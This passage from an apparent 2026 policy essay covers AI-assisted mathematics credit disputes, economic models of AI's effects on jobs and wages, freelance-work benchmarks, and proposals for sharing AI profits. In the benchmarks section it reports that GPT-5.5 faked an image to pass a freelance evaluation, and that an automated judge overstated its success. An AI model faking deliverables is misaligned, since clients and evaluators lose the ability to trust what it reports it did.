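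Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents had benefited from work he had done using its models. OpenAI denies that anyone saw the work or accessed his data, and says the proofs differ significantly. It concedes that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

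Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's records. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether scientists can safely use a developer's tools for unpublished work when the developer may be competing with them. A promise in the terms of service probably won't reassure them now. A developer could exclude research accounts from training by default and let an outside auditor search its access logs whenever somebody complains. Before starting a large run, it should also record what it has heard about other people's progress. The rumour alone was valuable to OpenAI because it suggested that these problems were within reach.

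The argument between the two teams also drew attention away from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose method both teams relied on. They had stacked infinitely many smooth layers to build solutions that blow up, but the force needed to drive the fluid was rough. The AI-assisted teams found ways to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

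Prize rules haven't been updated for AI-assisted research. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should get its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's president said its rules date from "a pre-AI era".

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has done more than most institutions to adapt to AI. It changed its policies because people can now use AI to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. For 2027, each author may appear on at most five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, but every listed author must be human. An author must also explain the work in a 20-to-30-minute video,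 and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

Submissions have risen despite the rules. The two previous conferences drew about 800 each, and the organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC lists 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, each of the 99 committee members has about 50 to write or assign to outside reviewers. The videos total roughly 700 hours.

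The video rule is still a good idea for a developer to borrow. The developer could refuse to announce a result until a named person, on its staff or outside, can explain the argument and answer questions about it. If nobody can explain the result yet, the developer could publish the proof without a press release, credit the model and the earlier work, and leave the author line empty until somebody understands the proof.

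## Planning for effects on jobs, wages and growth

Few people prove theorems for a living, so AI's success in mathematics has had little effect on the labour market. AI could affect office work more, because about 62% of US workers have management, professional, sales or clerical jobs, where people mostly use AI. A developer needs some idea of what will happen to these workers, and knowing when AGI will arrive won't provide it. Economists disagree about whether AI will bring growth of 2.5% a year or more than 20%, and about whether wages will rise or collapse.

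### The task model

Most of these economists start from the same assumptions. The economy's output comes from many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or unloading a truck. People can do all of them, while capital (machines, including chips that run AI) can do only some. When AI becomes the cheaper way to do a task, firms automate it. The displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. But the automated tasks become cheap and plentiful, which makes the remaining tasks more valuable and pushes wages up.

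Which effect is larger depends partly on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution and usually set it below 1, which means that a shortage of any one task limits total output. At 0.5, a common choice, output from equally important tasks is the harmonic mean of their quantities. The same average is used in measures of AGI, where one low score reduces it sharply.

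Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a quantity of 1, and AI makes some of them 100 times as plentiful.

| Tasks automated | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Five | 2.0 |
| Eight | 4.8 |
| Nine | 9.2 |
| All ten | 100 |

When output depends on ten tasks, automating five of them only doubles it, even if AI makes those five a million times as plentiful. Automating the last task raises output more than automating the first nine combined. For this reason, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth won't speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of these "weak links".

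In the same example, automating five tasks roughly quadruples pay for the other five, because they are now scarce, but leaves half of the workers with nothing to do. If those workers can all move into the remaining tasks, output grows by a factor of 3.9 instead of doubling, and everyone earns nearly four times as much as before. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people can change jobs. It also depends on having enough chips to make the automated tasks so plentiful. With too few chips, wages can fall even while half the work still needs people.

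### What the main models predict

The lowest well-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. Acemoglu estimated that within ten years firms would profitably use AI on about 4.6% of the economy's work and save about 14.4% on it, which gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. He expected income from capital to grow faster than income from labour, but nothing close to a collapse in wages.

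Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, and the result is small because the inputs are. Those inputs came from ratings and trials of 2023 AI. With 30% of tasks and a 40% saving, the same formula gives 12%. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research, so it is a poor guide to AGI, which Acemoglu wasn't trying to model.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how AGI could affect output and wages. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assumes that AI takes over harder ones each year. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, output and wages both grow at about 2% a year, much as they have for a century. If there is a limit to how hard tasks get, AI eventually reaches it, and output growth settles at 18% a year.

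Wages then collapse, because no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. With the paper's starting values, the wage falls by almost two-thirds, from about 1.4 units to 0.5, and stays there. Wages rise slightly before they collapse if full automation takes 20 years, but collapse after about three years if it takes five.

Wages can collapse even without AGI. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, AI automates many tasks quickly and then gets stuck on a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse because automation has happened faster than investment in machines, and start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh also find that a fixed resource such as land or minerals makes things worse for workers, even if automation is slow. But wages could keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for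 people, such as those of priests and judges.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to a time when AI can do all work and compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing (such as producing energy), from supplementary work, which doesn't (perhaps live performance). AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. Output then grows at the same rate as compute, though he gives no number for that rate.

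In his model, nobody can earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. If $20,000 of compute can do a translator's annual work, the translator can earn at most $20,000 a year. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but only because other income grows so much. Total wages are at least as high as they were before AGI, since workers could otherwise go back to producing things in the old way.

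That conclusion seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, but workers in their model need capital, and after AGI the owners of capital can earn more by using it to replace people. Workers who wanted to keep working as before would have to pay the higher post-AGI price for their machines. Restrepo accepts that his argument weakens if the old way of working needs other scarce resources. Nearly all real work does, so I would not assume from his argument that wages will be protected.

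Restrepo's long run could also be far off. He cites estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and matching eight billion would take another 16 to 23 doublings of computing power. It would take fewer if AI can do a job with less computing than a brain uses, as it already does in arithmetic.

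Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulation adds investment. Investors spend AI revenue on more chips and research, which produces more AI workers. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks. They then assumed that investors are unsure how far automation will go, that developers capture only part of the value of their research, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

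The simulation's default settings give 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Those settings also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the size of the largest announced project. Either investors were investing far too little or the simulation leaves out something they knew about. The simulation also doesn't calculate wages.

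| Model | Assumption that drives the result | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI saves a little money on about 5% of tasks | Productivity up 0.66% in ten years | No collapse |
| Korinek and Suh | AI reaches the hardest human task | 18% a year afterwards | Fall by almost two-thirds |
| Restrepo | Compute grows without limit | Same rate as compute | Capped by the cost of compute, but total wages no lower than before AGI |
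| *GATE* | Investment multiplies AI workers | Over 20% a year with 30% of tasks | Not calculated |

### How long the weak links last

The high-growth models also contain weak links. *GATE*'s elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, close to Korinek and Suh's 0.5. These models differ from more cautious economists' forecasts mostly in how soon AI reaches the slow tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use historical data to study how automation affects growth. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth therefore came mainly from moving more tasks to machines. If US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. If the historical pattern continues, growth reaches only 2.5%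 a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060.

One weakness is that Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". A bigger one is that the past may be a bad guide to a technology that can learn new tasks by itself. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, but expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner. If the AI Futures Project is roughly right about 2027, the historical pace of automation is much too slow for office work, though it may still be about right for plumbing.

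### Three scenarios for 2030

Developers rarely budget as far ahead as 2075. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) cover the years to 2030 and separate "cognitive" workers, the 62% in office-type jobs, from everyone else. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company with an interest in the results, but they publish every assumption and assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

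| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Economic growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

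Electricians do well in the extreme case because their work has become scarce. This depends on Korinek and colleagues' assumption that robots will not improve much by 2030.

The results also depend heavily on two less obvious assumptions: how readily employers cut pay and how quickly the economy can build more capital. If wages are fully flexible, cognitive unemployment in the extreme case is only 2.6%, but cognitive wages end up more than 42% below the path without AI. If wages hardly move, unemployment reaches 24%. If capital is slow to build, the average wage in the extreme case is 9.2% lower than without AI, instead of 9.7% higher. A shortage of chips and power could therefore hurt workers as well as developers.

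Every economist's growth forecast depends on some assumption about AI. Cunningham (2025) collected published forecasts along with their assumptions. Goldman Sachs, for example, assumes that AI can replace up to a quarter of current work, and forecasts that it will raise productivity by 15% over about ten years, or roughly 1.4% a year. The forecast leaves out robotics and outdoor work. A planner who expects AI to replace more than a quarter of work needs to know that assumption to make use of the 15% figure.

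Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults about the model's assumptions: what AI will be able to do by 2030, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will take to find a new job. They ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and about 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it. The public has no special knowledge of these topics, but a developer could usefully put the same questions to economists and its own engineers to find out which assumptions they disagree about.

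### Tests on paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of whether AI can do jobs people pay for. It contains 240 real freelance projects, including floor plans, advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. People compare each AI's work with what the paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

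The best AI scored 2.5% in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The top score has doubled roughly every three months, though a percentage can't keep doubling for long. The second-best model scored only 21.3%, so much of the latest jump comes from a single model.

An AI model that can do a project may still not be the cheaper option. In July, the testers let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If Fable 5.2 spent that much every time, each acceptable result would cost $150 / 0.413, or about $363, excluding the cost of checking the work and discarding failures. The median project in the test paid $200, and the average about $580. The $150 is a ceiling, so the true cost is probably lower, but the saving on small jobs may not be large yet.

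Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives two further reasons for caution. First, an automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times the human judges' figure. GPT-5.5 had also faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D file. Second, AI did no worse on projects that took people longer. METR's time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder, so a forecast based on them may not carry over from software to projects like these.

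OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more professions and bases its tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In October 2025, it found that the best models were already approaching experts in the quality of their work. That same month, the best AI scored just 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. A planner who had seen only one of the tests would have misjudged how AI performed on the other. OpenAI did not publish a newer GDPval score with GPT-6 Astra.

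Neither test covers anything close to a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. They don't require finding out what the client really wants or dealing with the client's boss three months later.

### How much AI people use at work

A quarter of US businesses use AI, up from 18% in late 2025, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). A firm where one person drafts emails with AI counts the same in these figures as a firm that has automated its call centre.

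In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they use it daily. People can report how often they use a program, but they are bad at judging how much time it saves, as METR's trial with software developers showed. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than the year before. That effect could be tiny, and managers who pushed to buy AI have a reason to see one.

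The Anthropic Economic Index measures AI use directly by classifying conversations with Claude. Users hand the task over to Claude in about half of the conversations on Anthropic's app and three-quarters of those that come through other companies' software. The index can't show whether anyone used the result, or what people do with other companies' AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate from this kind of data that tasks with significant AI use make up about 14% of all work. From Census surveys, they estimate that people use AI in perhaps one in ten instances of such a task. Multiplying the two estimates suggests that people use AI for about 1.4% of the economy's work.

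That is very small next to a 41% score on freelance projects. It helps explain why AI has had so little visible effect on national employment and wages so far.

### Young workers and freelancers

AI may affect entry-level workers first, because employers give them the simplest tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined payroll records for millions of US workers. Since late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed occupations, after adjusting for firm-wide changes. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline.

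The pattern is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't prove one. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and employers tend to hire fewer beginners when rates rise. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. However, their data ended in 2024, before AI agents were very useful, and the average effect could easily be small even if the youngest workers did badly. Neither study shows what happened in 2026.

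Newer figures come from freelance platforms, where clients can stop posting jobs without having to dismiss anyone. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. In 2025, postings had dropped 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Upwork's managers blamed AI for weak demand for contracts of $500 or less.

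Some clients may have moved to other platforms, and there is no comparison group, but it is hard to think of a reason other than AI for small, simple jobs to fall so much faster than the rest. In the first quarter of 2026, contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% but paid 13% less on average. By contrast, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. These findings could both be true of different kinds of project. A beginner who used to write product descriptions may not be able to get the bigger jobs, since clients ask for an expert in nearly half of the AI-related IT projects on Upwork.

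### Whether adoption will take years or decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, however fast the models improve. They think the gap between what AI can do and how much people use it is normal. Somebody has to turn a model into a product, workers have to learn to use it, and organizations have to change how they operate. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings. Where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, regulators and insurers will slow adoption further, usually for good reasons.

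Adoption could also be fast, because an agent that can do a whole job doesn't require a firm to reorganize its work. Factory owners had to move their machines when they replaced steam engines with electric motors, but a client can send an agent the same brief that used to go to a freelancer. If established firms are slow to adopt agents, new firms can use them from the start and undercut them on price. The Center for AI Safety says AI may soon be able to do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people.

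The main question is whether agents will do whole jobs. If an agent can do 80% of a job, the employer has to work out who does the other 20%, who checks the agent's work, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of reorganization to be slow. If an agent can do the whole job, much of their argument no longer applies, except where the law requires a person. As of December 2026, the best agent fails on most freelance projects, so their view fits the present better. But the best score was only 2.5% a year earlier, and I wouldn't rely on it staying below 80% for decades.

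A rough calculation puts adoption by firms between the two. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. If AI use among US firms, which rose from 18% to 25% in a year, continues along such a curve, half of them will use AI by mid-2029 and 90% by late 2034. Deep use would come later, unless agents that can do whole jobs speed up adoption.

A developer should plan for different parts of the economy to change at different speeds. Small contracts for text, images and data are already changing within months. Hospitals and courts could take decades to change even with AGI, and most office jobs are somewhere in between.

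### What a developer can do

The easiest step for a developer is to publish usage data. Korinek and colleagues used data published by Anthropic to set a starting point for their scenarios. Good data would cover each occupation every quarter, distinguish tasks the AI completes from tasks it assists with, and include use through other companies' software. Such data makes forecasts less speculative, but nobody has shown that it makes workers better off. Because a developer has an incentive to publish the flattering parts, outside researchers should choose the questions to study.

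A developer can also warn workers in the occupations most likely to be affected. There is decent evidence that notice helps when a particular employer plans a layoff. *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*, by Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, found that Swedish workers with longer notice went on to better-paid jobs. A warning to a whole profession is much vaguer, and a wrong one does harm. A student who believed Hinton's forecast about radiologists would have passed up a good career. A developer should therefore name the tasks likely to be affected, rather than whole occupations, and give its evidence. For instance, it could tell translators' associations that clients accepted its model's translations of 60% of ordinary business documents but only 10% of contracts.

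Releasing an AI agent in stages gives workers time to move into new jobs. Suppose a new agent would displace 12,000 customer-service workers, and local employers can hire 1,000 of them a month. If the developer releases the agent everywhere at once, it takes a year for all of them to find work, and they spend a combined 72,000 months unemployed. If it releases the agent to a quarter of the market every three months, the total is 18,000. If a rival releases a similar agent to everyone after the first three months, the total is 45,000, which is still 27,000 fewer than if the developer had released everywhere at once.

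The evidence for staging AI releases comes from economic models. Korinek and Suh find that slower automation can raise wages considerably, but with growing losses in output. Restrepo finds that wages change smoothly when a shortage of compute sets the pace of automation, but can jump up or down when better algorithms set it, because firms then adopt each advance at once. A developer with plenty of chips and a sudden breakthrough could cause such a jump, so staging is most useful then. Staging also makes customers wait, and nobody has yet tested whether it keeps anyone in work.

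Retraining has the longest record, with mixed results. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of US programmes that train low-paid workers for particular industries, and found substantial, lasting gains in earnings. Those programmes selected applicants carefully and helped them find jobs with employers who were hiring. Less focused training has usually done worse. None of the trials covered workers such as accountants in their fifties, so the gains may not extend to them.

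Workers who lose cognitive jobs to AI may be the hardest to help. In US data from before AI, unemployed sales and office workers found work outside the cognitive occupations 28% of the time, but managers and professionals did so only 10% of the time. In the past, workers who lost their jobs and found new ones typically took pay cuts of 10% to 20%, and those who changed occupation lost the most. A developer with $50 million for retraining can train 5,000 people at $10,000 each. It should fund places only where employers have agreed to interview the graduates, and award some places by lottery to test whether the training works. If AI displaces millions, no company's training budget will be enough, and governments will have to decide what to do through taxes and public payments.

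### Signs that the plan is failing

AI did about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. That share has to double every 28 months to reach 4% by the start of 2030, as in the modest scenario. It has to double about every 13 months in the substantial scenario and every nine or ten months in the extreme one. A developer can track this growth among its own customers long before it shows up in official statistics. The thresholds below are examples for a developer that has planned for the substantial scenario.

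| Indicator | Sign of failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of customers' work | It doubles in under ten months for two quarters running | Plan for the extreme scenario |
| Entry-level vacancies in exposed occupations | They fall ten points more than other vacancies | Move training money to beginners and slow the next release |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | It passes 4.5% before 2030 without a recession | Ask governments to prepare wider support |
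| Time displaced workers take to find a job | It rises from the normal three months to more than eight | Lengthen the gaps between release stages |
| Earnings of people who won a training place | They are no higher after a year than those of people who lost the lottery | Close the programme and try another |
| Customers' profits from AI | They stay flat while usage doubles | Check whether AI is replacing workers without producing much more |

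In the last row, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI spreads as in the substantial scenario, but that nearly all of it replaces people, no new tasks appear, and capital builds up slowly. The economy is still 7.2% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, but workers' total income is lower. Holding cognitive workers' income steady would take 84% of the gains.

Calm employment figures in 2027 would be weak evidence about which of the three scenarios is under way, because the scenarios differ little until after that year. A developer that waits for the national unemployment rate to move will therefore start its training programmes too late.

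## Sharing the gains

Most people get their share of the economy through wages. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, workers receive 45% of US income, compared with 60% without AI. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as shares, buildings and chips. If AI later replaces most labour, people who own little capital will depend on others sharing the gains with them.

### Why capital might take nearly everything

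*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, takes this reasoning to its conclusion. Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Patel is the podcaster who asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more compute. The paper starts from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn better returns on their savings.

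They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker who already has two hammers gains little from a third, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit earned less and workers became more valuable. Suppose a country has $100 billion of capital that earns 10%, or $10 billion a year. If the capital doubles and the return falls to 4%, the owners' income drops to $8 billion. This effect helped keep capital's share of income in rich countries between 20% and 40%.

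Robots that can do all the work would end the correction, because they don't need people to operate them. Doubling the capital from $100 billion to $200 billion might then lower the return only to 9%, which would raise the owners' income to $18 billion. As the number of robots grows, capital's share of income approaches 100%.

Income would then depend on who owns the capital, and ownership is very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and automation adds little to the value of a cheap house.

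The gap would also keep growing. Suppose rich families earn 10% a year on their wealth and save four-fifths of that, while everyone else earns 7% and saves two-fifths. Rich families' wealth then grows by 8% a year and everyone else's by 2.8%, so the ratio between them more than quadruples in 30 years.

Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. Oil and minerals wouldn't replace it, since natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income. Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive worldwide tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

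### Doubts about the argument

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it will reach 100%. Reaching 100% would require either machines that are perfect substitutes for people or capital that grows forever. For capital to keep growing, each new machine has to earn more than it costs to own, however many machines already exist. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% annual return, the hardware has to earn more than 33% a year, permanently. A shortage of land or energy could push returns below that level, and capital's share might then settle at 70% or 80%.

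Albrecht's objection to the tax is more useful to a planner. Suppose savers won't invest for less than 5% after tax, and the government takes half the return. Capital then has to earn 10% before tax, so investors build fewer machines, which raises the return on each one to that level. Workers have less equipment, so their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing.

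Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would slow growth. In January they added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. This would spread income but not ownership, which they also want to spread because it brings political power.

Others think the argument leaves out the biggest dangers. thezvi points out in *Dos Capital* that it rests on an unstated assumption that the world continues to support humanity. A commenter under the original essay expects AI systems to end up owning the capital, in which case taxing rich families would achieve little.

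Albrecht is probably right that capital's share of national income would reach 100% only under extreme assumptions, but the case for sharing the gains doesn't need those assumptions. The poorer half of Americans own about 1% of publicly traded stock. If capital received 70% of national income and its ownership were distributed like stock ownership today, that half would get about 0.7% of national income from capital.

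### Ways to share

| Method | Who controls the money | Can anybody enforce it? | Do people abroad benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Whoever the contract names | Yes, if the contract has no loopholes | Yes, by design |
| Shares held by a foundation | The foundation's board | Partly, since the law restricts what a charity can do | If the board chooses |
| Founders' pledges | The founders | Not unless they sign something binding | If the founders choose |
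| Taxes on capital or AI use | A government | Yes, though capital can move | Only through foreign aid or a treaty |
| Public wealth fund | A government or its appointees | Yes, once it is law | Usually not |
| Cash payments | A government or a donor | Yes, if the law creates a right to them | Only if somebody funds them there |
| Free or cheap AI | The developer | No, unless it signs a contract | Yes, wherever the service is available |

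### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise, well in advance, to donate part of any extremely large profits. The promise works like an income tax with brackets, except that the brackets depend on the size of the world economy. These are the paper's preliminary rates:

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share the company donates |
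|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profit is 2% of world output would owe:

- nothing on the first 0.1%
- 1% of the next 0.9%, which is 0.009% of world output
- 20% of the last 1%, which is 0.2% of world output.

The total is 0.209% of world output, or just over 10% of the company's profit. If world output is $120 trillion, the company makes $2.4 trillion and donates about $251 billion. Shared equally among 8.3 billion people, that is about $30 each per year, which would matter to somebody living on $3 a day but wouldn't replace a wage anywhere. A company whose profit was 10% of world output would pay about $260 per person.

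The brackets also start so high that a company owes nothing until its profit passes $120 billion, which is more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

A contract can bind a company, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting. If the company in the example split in half, each half would owe only 0.009% of world output, and the total donation would fall from $251 billion to about $22 billion. The company could also spend its revenue on more chips and report hardly any profit. A usable contract would have to count related companies together and limit what they can deduct.

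The clause was meant to be cheap because companies would sign it long before they had any windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at $649 million in today's terms for a company with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year by 2060. They argue that this low expected cost makes the promise legal in the US, where courts judge a donation by what directors could expect when they agreed to it.

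That argument gets weaker as AGI gets closer. At the paper's discount rate of 10%, a 10% chance of owing $251 billion a year from the end of 2032 costs a company about $156 billion today, which would give shareholders much more reason to sue. A developer that likes the idea should sign soon or start with lower rates.

The clause's main advantage over a tax is that the money can go to any country. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives another reason to share widely: generative AI draws on centuries of human work that its developers didn't pay for.

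### OpenAI's profit cap and the Foundation's shares

OpenAI's structure once included something similar. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the company's October 2025 recapitalization ended this arrangement.

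The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares instead. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued them at about $130 billion at the time in *Built to benefit everyone*. He said the Foundation remained in control and would get more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025), so the Foundation held roughly 26%.

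OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). If the Foundation neither sold shares nor received more, new shares sold this year would have reduced its holding to about 22%, worth $275 billion.

A cap and a shareholding have very different effects if AGI turns out to be enormously profitable. Suppose the caps would have limited investors to $1 trillion in total.

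| Total paid out by the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 22% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $110 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $220 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $440 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The shares are better for the nonprofit up to about $1.3 trillion and much worse after that. OpenAI therefore gave up most of the public's claim in the case the cap was designed for. In return, the Foundation has shares it can sell now, and the company can raise money more easily. For example, SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if the restructuring had failed.

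The Foundation can spend its money anywhere, but even $275 billion is little when spread across the world's population. If it sold 5% of its shares each year, it would have about $14 billion a year to spend, or $1.70 per person.

### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as Dario Amodei announced in January in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Fortune (2026) cited Forbes estimates that each founder was worth $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. Anthropic's value has since risen considerably, so the pledge is now worth more.

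A pledge like this depends on the founders' continued goodwill. The Institute for Policy Studies found that of 22 early signatories of the Giving Pledge who had died, only eight had given away the promised half of their fortunes. Anthropic's founders could remove most of the doubt by moving shares into an irrevocable charitable trust. Naming trustees who don't work for the company would also settle who controls the money.

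### What the developers want governments to do

In 2026 both companies published ideas for public policy. OpenAI's paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, came out in April. According to The Decoder, its proposals include a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay. On the paper's web page, OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who develop them.

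Amodei's own proposals, published in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, start with better data on job losses and incentives to keep people employed. One such incentive is wage insurance, which compensates workers who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. He also suggests universal capital accounts, which would give people assets as well as income.

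Anthropic's accompanying framework links the response to the unemployment rate. WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI’s economic impact* (2026) describes levels of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" rate. The framework adds basic income and shared ownership at the highest level. Unemployment was 4.3% at the time.

Setting triggers in advance is sensible, but unemployment alone is a poor trigger. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, at least 11% of all workers would normally be unemployed, which passes the framework's second level. If wages are fully flexible, however, unemployment stays low and cognitive workers' pay ends up more than 40% lower than it would be without AI. The framework might then prompt almost no response to a collapse in pay. It also needs a trigger such as a 10% fall in median pay or in labour's share of income.

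### Public funds and taxes

Senator Bernie Sanders has put forward the most ambitious bill. Under it, leading AI companies would hand over half their stock in a one-time tax, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. The resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and could use its votes to block company decisions.

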